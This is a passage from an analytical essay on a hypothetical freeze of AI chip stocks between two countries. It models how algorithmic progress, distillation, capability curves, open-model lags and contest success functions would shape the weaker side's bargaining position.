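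For the earlier, flatter part of the record, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress between the two must have come from post-training, which helps explain why estimates based on pretraining are lower than those based on benchmarks. Pretraining may still have become more efficient, though, since OpenAI may have reached the same loss with less compute.

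The measurements are also open to doubt. Different models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with a similar record of falling loss at Anthropic. Neither company's curve includes what models learn from reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards good answers.

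### Research on a fixed stock of chips

All these rates come from years when developers' compute was growing quickly. A freeze would end that growth, which might slow algorithmic progress.

How far it would fall can be explored with Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, in which new methods come from experiments that need compute. One way to write the model down is

growth rate of M = c × E^λ ÷ M^β

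where M is the efficiency multiplier, E is the compute that goes into experiments, and c is a constant. The exponent λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If E keeps growing at a steady rate, M eventually grows at λ ÷ β times that rate. Halving the growth of experimental compute therefore halves the growth of M in the long run. If E stops growing altogether, M still rises, but more and more slowly.

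How much more slowly depends on β. In every row of the table below, efficiency triples in the first year of the freeze and E stays fixed. The last row is the case already worked out, in which the multiplier rises by 2 each year.

| β | Multiplier after 2 years | Multiplier after 3 years | Absolute gap after 3 years | B's lag after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas get no harder) | 9 | 27 | 243 | 2.1 years |
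| 0.25 | 7.1 | 14.4 | 130 | 4.8 years |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 92 | 9.4 years |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 63 | 31.5 years |

The ratio is 10 in every row. Someone who watched only the first year of the freeze couldn't tell the rows apart, yet B's lag after three years ranges from 2 years to more than 30.

History gives some reason to doubt the most severe slowdowns. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Developers could have found about half of them even under very strict caps, such as eight H100 chips or the compute used to train GPT-2. A freeze at present stocks would be much less strict. Even the low estimates of China's stock exceed a million H100-equivalents, enough for more than a hundred thousand eight-chip projects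 at once.

Barnett's result doesn't settle the question, because the caps apply to each innovation separately, while a freeze limits the total number of experiments a country can run. A freeze also prevents the steady growth in experiments that has accompanied past progress. Counting innovations gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a new architecture. And the compute requirements of the more demanding innovations in the catalogue doubled every year, so the half that took little compute to discover may be a poor guide to those not yet discovered.

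Recent experience is also mixed. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that additional research labour, much of it from AI systems, has already made research go about twice as fast without compute running short. Davidson takes this as evidence against the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but thinks bottlenecks could still appear later. Progress might also slow considerably if the most valuable new methods pay off only in larger training runs than before.

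### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team based mainly at MIT, suggests that the largest past gains were of this kind. The researchers started with a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements were each worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a model with all the improvements would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced after 2017. The measured figure was 7.9, because some improvements overlapped.

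The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, which takes little compute with either design, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. But a current transformer and one without the main improvements made since 2017 got better with compute at almost the same rate, so the later improvements helped small and large models about equally.

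The researchers extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the scale of leading models in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with early transformers multiplied efficiency by 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, multiplied it by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the logarithmic total. At 10^16 FLOP, the whole decade of progress might have multiplied efficiency by only 20.

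The figure of 352 relies on extending the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is 25% larger or smaller, but the factors could change considerably. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. The study leaves out improvements in data and post-training, and it stops in 2023.

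Other small-scale work broadly agrees that ordinary refinements bring small gains and that the move from LSTMs to transformers brought a much larger one. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Sanderson and colleagues, found gains of around 1.7 times from individual components such as rotary embeddings, which track word order, and 20 to 50 times from the move to transformers at around 10^19 FLOP. The MIT team's estimate for that move at 2017 levels of compute is somewhat higher, at 77 times.

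Because efficiency gains depend on scale, measured rates of progress are a poor forecast of progress under a freeze. Mixture-of-experts transformers use only part of the model on each token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that when each in a series of modern transformers of this kind gets more compute than the last, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. The growing advantage over LSTMs comes entirely from larger training runs and requires no new inventions, so it would stop growing under a freeze that held the size of those runs constant.

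A company's own figures probably contain a milder version of the same distortion. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example. A company trains its 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. With the 2025 methods, it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain appears to be about 3. To measure the gain from the new methods alone, the company would have to train a model with them on only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5. Over three years of a freeze, a yearly gain of 2.5 instead of 3 would bring the multiplier to about 16 instead of 27. Davidson expects the correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time.

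Scale-dependent gains also give A more than B, even when both use the same methods. Suppose the benefit of a new method is proportional to K^s, where K is the compute in a training run and s is a small positive number. Effective compute is then proportional to K^(1+s), and a ratio of 10 becomes 10^(1+s). If s is 0.1, the ratio becomes 12.6. If efficiency also triples for both sides every year, A's lead after three years is 313 units instead of 243.

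An s of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the change from LSTMs to transformers implies a much larger value. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by 63% a year while the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so s was ln 1.63 ÷ ln 4.1, or about 0.35. That would turn a ratio of 10 into 22. But developers have already switched to transformers, and the improvements to transformers since 2017 had an s close to zero. A new architecture would therefore be a greater risk to B than another few years of refinements.

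With the new method, A's model outperforms B's by as much as a 12.6-fold difference in compute would have produced with the old methods. The gap between what the two sides' models can do has therefore grown, but B would still need ten times its present compute to match A.

In this formula, K is the compute in a single training run, not a national total. As long as five companies share A's chips and A's largest project has twice the compute of the other side's largest, an s of 0.1 raises that ratio only from 2 to 2.1. The effect applies only to training, so it doesn't give A more chips for running copies of the finished model.

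Better data may work in the opposite direction. Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless material, while large models can tolerate almost any data. They think better model design helped mainly by making very large training runs workable. If so, B would gain more from better data and A more from better design. But the models in their experiments were far smaller than those either country trains, and B's largest model might already be big enough to lose the benefit. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether progress among leading models depends on scale, so they had to assume that it doesn't.

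B may also have trouble finding scale-dependent methods. Such a method can show little benefit in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse, so a developer has to use a lot of compute before seeing its value. A has the compute to run more of these tests. If A publishes what it learns, B can use the method without repeating the search, but if A keeps the result secret, B may not know that the method is worth trying.

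### Copying and distillation

B's main advantage is that it can learn from a rival who is ahead. The easiest way is to copy A's ideas, and even a demonstration without any details is useful, because B's researchers learn from it which problems have a solution. B can also distill A's models, which means training a smaller model on their outputs, so that it learns from worked answers instead of having to extract everything from raw text.

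The savings can be large. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the original model's performance with 40% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and only 3% of the training compute. A saving of that size would more than offset B's tenfold disadvantage, at least in reproducing a model A has already built.

But distillation needs an existing model to copy, so it helps B reach what A could do some time ago much more than it helps B build something better than A's newest model. A can also use distillation, for example to make versions of its best models that need less compute, and then run more copies of them. Copying therefore shortens B's lag more reliably than it reduces A's lead in the latest capabilities.

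Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from April 2026, weighed these advantages against a tenfold difference in compute and concluded that copying and distillation can make the difference several times smaller, but not eliminate it. If "several" means three, a ratio of 10 falls to 3.3, as though B had three units of chips instead of one. A scale-dependent gain of s = 0.1 on A's side would raise the ratio only to 4.2, so on these figures B gains considerably more from copying than it loses through scale.

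A can partly control this advantage, however. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. A government could go further and tell its companies to keep their best models for internal use. B would then lose the outputs it trains on, and possibly much of its knowledge of what A had achieved, even if neither side's chip stock changed.

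It is hard to say how much slower B's progress would then be. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled and still found a gain of 6 times a year, with similar results when those models were included. This suggests that distillation is not the main source of progress. But developers often don't disclose whether they used another model's outputs, so some distilled models probably remained in the data.

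B's negotiators should therefore calculate the lag both with and without access to A's models, assuming that the freeze itself doesn't slow research. The lag is about ten months with access, using the catch-up median of 16 times a year. Without access, it is about 15 months at 6 times a year and 2.1 years at 3 times a year.

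## Translating effective compute into capability

After three years of the freeze, A has 270 units of effective compute and B has 27. Governments care about what those units let them do, such as writing software, finding flaws in it or analysing intelligence. To estimate this, the negotiators need a curve that relates effective compute to capability. The curve determines whether the gap in capability stays the same, shrinks or grows.

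On a chart with effective compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, B always sits a factor of ten to the left of A, and every tripling of efficiency moves both the same distance to the right. If the capability curve is a straight line, the vertical gap between them stays constant. If the curve flattens to the right, the gap shrinks, and if it steepens, the gap grows.

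### Four curves for one freeze

The straight line comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimated that capability rises by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of training compute. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. A tenfold difference in effective compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, a little over a third of the gap between those two models. Suppose B's best model starts at 2.35 and A's at 2.74. If effective compute triples every year for three years, both scores rise by 0.55 and A is still 0.39 ahead.

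Prediction error gives a curve that flattens. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a standard formula for loss:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.7 is a floor on loss that extra compute cannot lower. If B trains with 10^24 FLOP and A with 10^25, B's loss is 0.204 above the floor and A's is 0.143, a gap of 0.061. A 27-fold gain in efficiency cuts both amounts above the floor by 40%, so the gap falls to 0.037.

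The length of task that a model can finish gives a curve that steepens. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long people take over it, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that they could predict it from their capability scores:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Combining this with the logarithmic formula makes the time horizon proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.62 (3.69 × 0.168). At the start, B's model can handle one-hour tasks and A's can handle 4.2-hour tasks. After three years, B's can handle 7.7-hour tasks and A's 32-hour tasks. The ratio is still 4.2, but the gap has grown from about 3 hours to 24.

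Finally, each side can use its chips to run copies of a model of fixed ability. Suppose one unit of chips runs 1,000 copies on the first day, and better methods cut the compute each copy needs by two-thirds every year. The number of copies is then proportional to effective compute, so the gap grows from 9,000 copies to 243,000 in three years.

| Measure | A and B at the start | Gap | A and B after 3 years | Gap |
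|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 2.74 and 2.35 | 0.39 | 3.29 and 2.90 | 0.39 |
| Loss above the floor | 0.143 and 0.204 | 0.061 | 0.086 and 0.122 | 0.037 |
| Task length (hours) | 4.2 and 1 | 3.2 | 32 and 7.7 | 24 |
| Copies (thousands) | 10 and 1 | 9 | 270 and 27 | 243 |

### The evidence for the capability scale and task lengths

Ho and colleagues built their scale from 1,324 benchmark scores. Their method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100% as capability increases. Capability on this scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Because the method assumes nothing about compute, this is evidence for the straight line. The method also fits individual benchmarks reasonably well.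 Where a benchmark had more than 40 scores, it explained on average 81% of their variation.

The slope of 0.168 is much less certain, since the Llama generations behind it give slopes from 0.12 to 0.20. At those extremes, A's lead would be 0.28 or 0.46. The uncertainty matters more for task lengths, where the gap after three years could be from 8 to 51 hours. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency gains don't depend on scale, but a scale-dependent gain would also steepen the line and widen A's lead.

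A single score also doesn't show differences between skills. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on one that uses images. So A might lead B by 0.39 overall, but by much more or much less in the skill that B worries about.

The constant gap of 0.39 depends on the choice of capability scale. Replacing every score with its exponential and adjusting the formula to match would leave the predicted benchmark results unchanged, but the gap would grow every year. The benchmark data show which model is better and what each is likely to score, but not whether a step from 2.35 to 2.74 is worth as much as a step from 2.90 to 3.29. Task length is easier to interpret because an hour of work means the same thing at both ends of the scale.

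Whitfill and colleagues tested the task-length curve more directly. They compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single power law explained 91% of the variation in task length within the families. Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of data, and adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%.

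However, the largest models did somewhat worse than the power law predicts, and the adjustment may not fully explain why. If the curve bends there, the gap in hours would grow more slowly than in the table. The researchers also inferred many of the task lengths from benchmark scores instead of measuring them, and they do not consider two families enough to settle the question.

### Whether modestly funded models catch up

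Gundlach and colleagues argue that, because the loss curve flattens, "meek" models (those trained on a modest budget) will approach the performance of the best ones. In their example, one developer keeps its training budget at $1,000 while another starts at the same level and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both, chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and methods become 2.8 times as efficient.

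The big spender's advantage in loss grows at first. According to their formula, it peaks a little over three years after the budgets were equal, then declines because the big spender's loss is so close to the floor that more compute hardly lowers it. Under an older estimate of how loss responds to compute, the peak would come at about ten years.

In this example, a freeze stops A from outspending B on new chips, so A's advantage in loss starts to shrink on the first day. But if the agreement weights chips by performance, B also loses the annual gain from better hardware. With efficiency tripling every year, the gap in loss takes about four years to halve.

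Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would have to read to tell which of two models predicts it better. For the running example, their formula gives about 43 tokens on the first day and 72 after three years, at 95% confidence. The models become harder to tell apart, but 72 tokens is only a few sentences.

The researchers found mixed results for real models. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use, the best quickly approached the best models at any price. When the researchers instead grouped models by parameter count, the gap to the leading models seemed constant or growing. They had little data for either comparison.

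Gundlach and colleagues also raise the main objection to their argument for convergence, which is that a small difference in loss may hide a large difference in ability. Very little ordinary text involves arithmetic, so a model that learns to add improves its average prediction only slightly, but it becomes much more useful to anyone who needs sums done. The argument also depends on models getting closer to a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that the text doesn't contain.

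In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the same three researchers and two colleagues reach a more qualified answer (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that any measure with an upper limit eventually shows convergence. A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so a follower that keeps improving must eventually get close to the leader. Many measures without a limit behave differently, and the same skill can often be measured either way.

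Suppose a long task consists of many steps, all of which must succeed. B's model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and A's in 0.7%, which matches the 30% difference in their loss above the floor. B then has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and A one of 99. After three years, both error rates have fallen by 40%, to 0.6% and 0.42%, and the models can manage 115 and 165 steps. The gap in error rates has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.18 percentage points, while the gap in task length has grown from 30 steps to 50. (A's tasks are only 1.4 times as long as B's here, compared with 4.2 in the table, because measured task lengths have risen faster with compute than loss alone would suggest.)

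Which of these gaps matters depends on the work. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible between checks, so the advantage of a better-funded model eventually becomes negligible. The other wants to hand the AI the longest possible task and will keep benefiting from more compute.

Their dividing line between convergence and divergence needs adjusting for a freeze. They assume that the leader's compute keeps growing faster than the follower's, so even a logarithmic measure shows a widening gap. Under that assumption, a measure with no upper limit converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Under a freeze the ratio stays at 10, so a logarithmic measure shows a constant gap. Measures that flatten relative to a logarithm then converge, and those that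 steepen relative to it diverge.

Games illustrate the logarithmic case. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of Hex, Connect Four and other games in which a program's rating rises with the logarithm of its training compute. If A and B trained programs under the freeze, the difference between their ratings would stay the same, and A's program would win the same share of games against B's every year. Both programs would also get better at beating people, until the difference between them no longer mattered to a human opponent, as in chess, where a smartphone can already beat the world champion.

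### Better models or more copies

The same freeze can therefore look stable for training and increasingly unequal for running models. Training uses a large amount of compute to produce one model, and each tenfold increase in compute improves that model by a limited amount. Running models doesn't have this limit, because the hundred-thousandth copy can do as much work as the first, provided there is work for it. The capability score suggests a steady gap if B fears that A will have a cleverer model, but if B fears that A will have more AI workers, the relevant gap grows by a factor of 27 in three years.

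A also has to choose between running a better model and running more copies, because better models are often larger and take more compute to run. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a model ten times as large takes 100 times as much compute to train. A's tenfold advantage would then let it train a model about 3.2 times as large as B's, and each copy would take about 3.2 times as much compute to run. On the first day, A could run 10,000 copies of a model like B's or about 3,200 copies of its own better model. B can run 1,000 copies of its model, so A can run more copies either way.

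Running more copies of a model can partly make up for its lower quality. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. The developer still has to recognise the correct answer, which is easy for a computer program that can be tested and hard for a military plan. Real benchmarks also contain problems that a weak model almost never solves, so success rates rise more slowly than this calculation suggests. Fogelson and colleagues report that extra compute at the time of use has also brought sharply diminishing returns in the length of tasks a model can complete. B could therefore use repeated attempts to match A's model on some checkable problems, but A can also use repeated attempts, and has ten times as many chips to run them on.

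Fogelson and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much a country gains from doing more tasks with the same compute for each. One use of extra copies, speeding up research, could matter especially under a freeze. In April 2026, Epoch AI pointed out that companies with more compute can run more of the best AI systems for this purpose. It thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A's extra copies would then give it better methods than B, and the assumption of equal gains would fail.

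B's position would improve if A published its models' weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download and run. B would then need only enough compute to run A's models, not to train comparable ones. It would have models of the same quality as A's but could run only a tenth as many copies. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the largest model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year, although part of that growth comes from better hardware, which a freeze would stop. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a related finding from August 2025, that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models of a year or less earlier.

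It is also harder to estimate the number of copies from a chip count than to estimate training compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that a chip's performance at running models can improve much more than its raw speed. If inspectors recorded two stocks as 10 to 1 in H100-equivalents, the ratio of copies they could run could be quite different.

### Measured capability lags

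Chinese and American developers provide a rough test of this, because some differ in compute by about as much as A and B. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 a year on their scale. A developer with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be 0.39 behind on that scale, so it should trail by about eight months.

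Most measured lags are shorter than that. The measurements usually compare open-weight models with closed models, which customers can use but not download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that the best open models were on average four months behind between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag may have shrunk by the end of 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

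These figures depend heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's four-month lag ends when the closed model is no longer significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. The lag is six months if the open model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Raschka's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, and it grew by a day for each day without a better open model.

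The measured lag also depends on the test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity. An earlier study by the UK's AI Security Institute, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a lag of four to seven months for two other Chinese models and described this as an improvement on the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found lags of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch AI suspects that open developers tune their models more to public tests, so private tests are probably the better guide for a negotiator.

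Compute is only one reason for a lag. The best American open model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain Ergo's lag. Companies also choose how much compute to spend on a model and whether to release their best one. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that the leading companies may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

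Comparing countries avoids some of these problems. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that the capability gap between American and Chinese models had stayed roughly constant, and tentatively guessed that this was because the compute gap had not changed much either. That fits the idea that a constant compute ratio produces a constant capability gap. But the gap in training compute had grown somewhat, and Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's chief executive, thought the real gap might be widening.

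B couldn't work out which curve is right from the lag, even if it measured the lag perfectly. If both sides use the same methods, B matches A's old model when B's effective compute reaches the level A used to train it. The wait is the same whether capability follows a logarithm, a power law or any other curve that rises with compute. To choose between the curves, researchers have to compare models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues did.

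The lags also come from years when chip stocks were growing quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capability has historically risen by 0.55 a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so a four-month lag is a gap of about 0.18. If chip stocks are frozen and efficiency triples each year, capability rises by only about 0.18 a year, and B would need a year to close the same gap. A six-month lag would become a year and a half.

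Methods were spreading too, and followers could train on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI's data include two models whose compute ratio is close to the running example's. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 148 on the index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150 and used about 11 times as much compute, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. At the median catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, an 11-fold saving should have taken more than ten months. Moonshot's own innovations may account for some of the difference, but Anthropic has accused the company of training on Claude's outputs. If A cut off B's access to its models' outputs when the freeze began, B's lag would probably grow beyond the year implied by the change in chip growth alone.

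## Translating capability into bargaining power and military advantage

A government's bargaining power depends partly on what it could get if talks failed. If A would probably win a war, it can demand most of whatever is in dispute. To find out whether a freeze weakens B, negotiators need to estimate each side's chance of winning from its effective compute. Economists make this kind of estimate with a contest success function, a formula that converts the two sides' efforts into each side's chance of victory or share of the prize.

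### Two formulas for one contest

The usual formula comes from Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. If E_A and E_B are the two sides' efforts, A's chance of winning is

E_A^m ÷ (E_A^m + E_B^m)

The exponent m controls how decisive an advantage is. When m is small, the outcome is mostly luck, and when m is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. Only the ratio of the efforts affects the result, so economists call this the ratio form.

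Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set it against an alternative that uses the difference between the efforts:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (E_A − E_B)))

This is the logistic curve, and its sensitivity, k, determines how much each unit of difference counts. In the running example, effort is effective compute, m is 1 and k is 0.1.

| Year | Absolute gap | A's chance, ratio form | A's chance, difference form |
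|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 27 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 81 | 0.91 | 0.9997 |

In the ratio form, A's chance of winning stays at 10/11 however far efficiency rises. In the difference form, it rises from 71% to near certainty in two years. B is still better off under the difference form for about the first ten months, since its chance starts at 29% instead of 9%.

Hirshleifer's main objection to the ratio form is that a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent who commits any resources at all. Countries that surrender usually keep something, because even an unopposed victor has to spend effort finding and extracting the spoils. In the difference form, if B committed nothing on the first day, its chance would fall only from 29% to 27%. But after two years of a freeze, A has 90 units, and B's chance if it commits nothing is about one in 8,000.

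Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit nearly ideal battles, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He expected the difference form to fit battles where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, and the victor gets tired or distracted. These are plausible guesses about war in general, but he did not test them on data.

The timing in the table depends heavily on k, which nobody has estimated for effective compute. If k is 1, A's chance is already 0.9999 on the first day, so the freeze can hardly make B's position worse. If k is 0.01, A's chance starts at 0.52, almost even, and takes three years to reach 0.92. Each tenfold reduction in k delays the same sequence by 2.1 years, because efficiency takes that long to grow tenfold.

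### The scale on which effort counts

The two forms are more closely related than they look. If effort in the difference form is the logarithm of effective compute, A's chance becomes

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (ln E_A − ln E_B))) = E_A^k ÷ (E_A^k + E_B^k)

which is the ratio form with k as the exponent. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe the two as the same function up to a logarithmic transformation. Two analysts who disagree about the forms may therefore disagree only about whether to take the difference in effective compute or in its logarithm.

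Other scales are possible, including the capability measures already calculated for the freeze. In each row of the next table, A's chance of winning depends on the difference in one measure, with the sensitivity set separately for each row so that A's chance starts at 10/11.

| What the difference is in | A's chance at the start | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (prediction error) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
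| Capability score | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Length of task completed | 0.91 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| Copies running | 0.91 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |

The same freeze can strengthen B, leave its position unchanged or nearly eliminate its chances, depending on which quantity is compared. Saying that the difference form applies is therefore very little help unless the analyst also names that quantity.

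Jia and colleagues also describe a derivation that clarifies the choice, in which each side's performance combines effort and luck, and the better performance wins. If luck adds to effort and follows a particular bell-like distribution, the result is the logistic difference form. If luck multiplies effort and follows a suitable distribution, the result is the ratio form.

If luck adds to effort, it is worth the same number of units however large the efforts are. At a sensitivity of 0.1, luck is typically worth 10 or 20 units, which can easily reverse a gap of 9 but not a gap of 243. If luck multiplies effort, a breakthrough might make B's effort count for 20 times as much as usual, which would beat A as easily in the third year as on the first day. So the negotiators can ask what could go wrong for A in the contest they have in mind, and whether it would still matter if both sides had 27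 times the effective compute. A storm that delays an attack by a day does more harm when more is happening each day, so its effect grows with effort, but the effect of a lucky guess that reveals one password probably doesn't.

### What the axioms require

*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) starts instead from properties that a contest might have and works out which formulas satisfy them. The basic properties are that the chances add up to one, that more effort raises a side's chance, and that swapping the two sides' efforts swaps their chances. The key axiom, for contests with more than two parties, is that the outcome between any two of them doesn't depend on what a third party does. Together with a consistency requirement for smaller contests, these properties imply that A's chance is f(E_A) ÷ (f(E_A) + f(E_B)), for some increasing function f.

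One more axiom, either scale invariance or translation invariance, is enough to determine the form of f. Scale invariance means that multiplying every side's effort by the same number doesn't change the chances of winning, and it leads to the ratio form. Translation invariance means that adding the same amount to every side's effort doesn't change those chances, and it leads to the logistic difference form.

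A shared efficiency gain multiplies both sides by the same factor, so it leaves their chances of winning unchanged in any scale-invariant contest, where only the ratio between the sides matters. If better methods instead added 20 units to each side, A would rise from 10 to 30 and B from 1 to 21. A's chance would stay at 0.71 in the difference form but fall from 0.91 to 0.59 in the ratio form. Keeping the absolute gap at 9, as B demands, would preserve the odds only in a translation-invariant contest, where only the difference matters.

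A common argument for scale invariance is that units shouldn't matter, since counting an army in soldiers instead of battalions doesn't make it stronger. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, call scale invariance a desirable property when effort is measured in money or military units such as battalions.

This argument doesn't settle the matter for a freeze, because tripling efficiency changes both sides' real capabilities, not just the units used to measure them. The difference form also gives the same result in new units if the analyst adjusts k. If the parties restate 10 units as 10,000 smaller ones, k falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 and A's chance is still 0.71.

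Hirshleifer, whom Cubel and Sanchez-Pages quote, later made a better argument against the logistic form. If only the difference counts, 1,000 soldiers against 999 have the same advantage as 3 against 2. Any sensible allowance for chance would make the larger battle closer to even. In the running example, the formula treats 10 units against 1 the same as 1,009 against 1,000.

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages show that a difference form need not have this flaw. For two sides, their formula is

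A's chance = ½ + ½ × (h(E_A) − h(E_B))

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The function h turns effort into impact. If h is a straight line, the formula is translation invariant. With a slope of 0.02, A's chance goes from 0.59 to 0.77 in the first year and reaches exactly 1 in the second. If h is a multiple of the logarithm, the formula is scale invariant, and with a multiple of 0.3, A's chance is 0.85 in every year of the freeze. Both are difference forms, and only the first penalises B for shared progress.

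Scale invariance also has a drawback, because it conflicts with Hirshleifer's view that extra forces should be most valuable when the two sides are about equal. He reasoned that going from slightly weaker to slightly stronger matters enormously in battle. In the logistic form, each added unit raises A's chance of winning by more than the last until A draws level with B, and by less after that. In the ratio form, which is scale invariant, this turning point always comes before A draws level. With an exponent of 3, it comes when A has about 79% of B's forces and a one-in-three chance of winning. Ewerhart (2021) proves in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that no smooth, symmetric contest function in which more effort always helps can both be scale invariant and have its turning point at equal forces.

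An analyst therefore has to give up one of the two properties or accept a formula with a kink. For a freeze at 10 to 1, it seems better to keep scale invariance and give up the turning point. The turning point describes what happens near equality, and A and B are far from equality unless A's companies keep their chips divided.

Real contests may also fall between the two axioms. *New contest success functions* (2014) derives all the formulas that satisfy a mixture of the two, with both of Skaperdas's forms as special cases. In such a contest, a freeze would shift the odds towards A, but more slowly than the logistic form suggests.

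### When a shift in power is too large to bargain over

A side that expects to become weaker has a reason to act early. War destroys part of what the two sides want, so some peaceful division is always better for both. But *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that the declining side may not accept compensation instead, because the side whose power is growing can't bind itself to honour a generous deal once it is stronger.

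In the model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Either can start a war, in which the winner takes everything from then on but the fighting destroys a share d of it. A's chance of winning is p now and will be p + Δ from the next period. B can then calculate its two options:

- By fighting now, B can expect (1 − p) × (1 − d) in each period.
- By waiting, B gets at most the whole benefit once. After that, A can demand what it would win by fighting with its new strength, so B's share is 1 − (p + Δ) × (1 − d).

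If both states care enough about the future, the single good period hardly counts, and B prefers to fight when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

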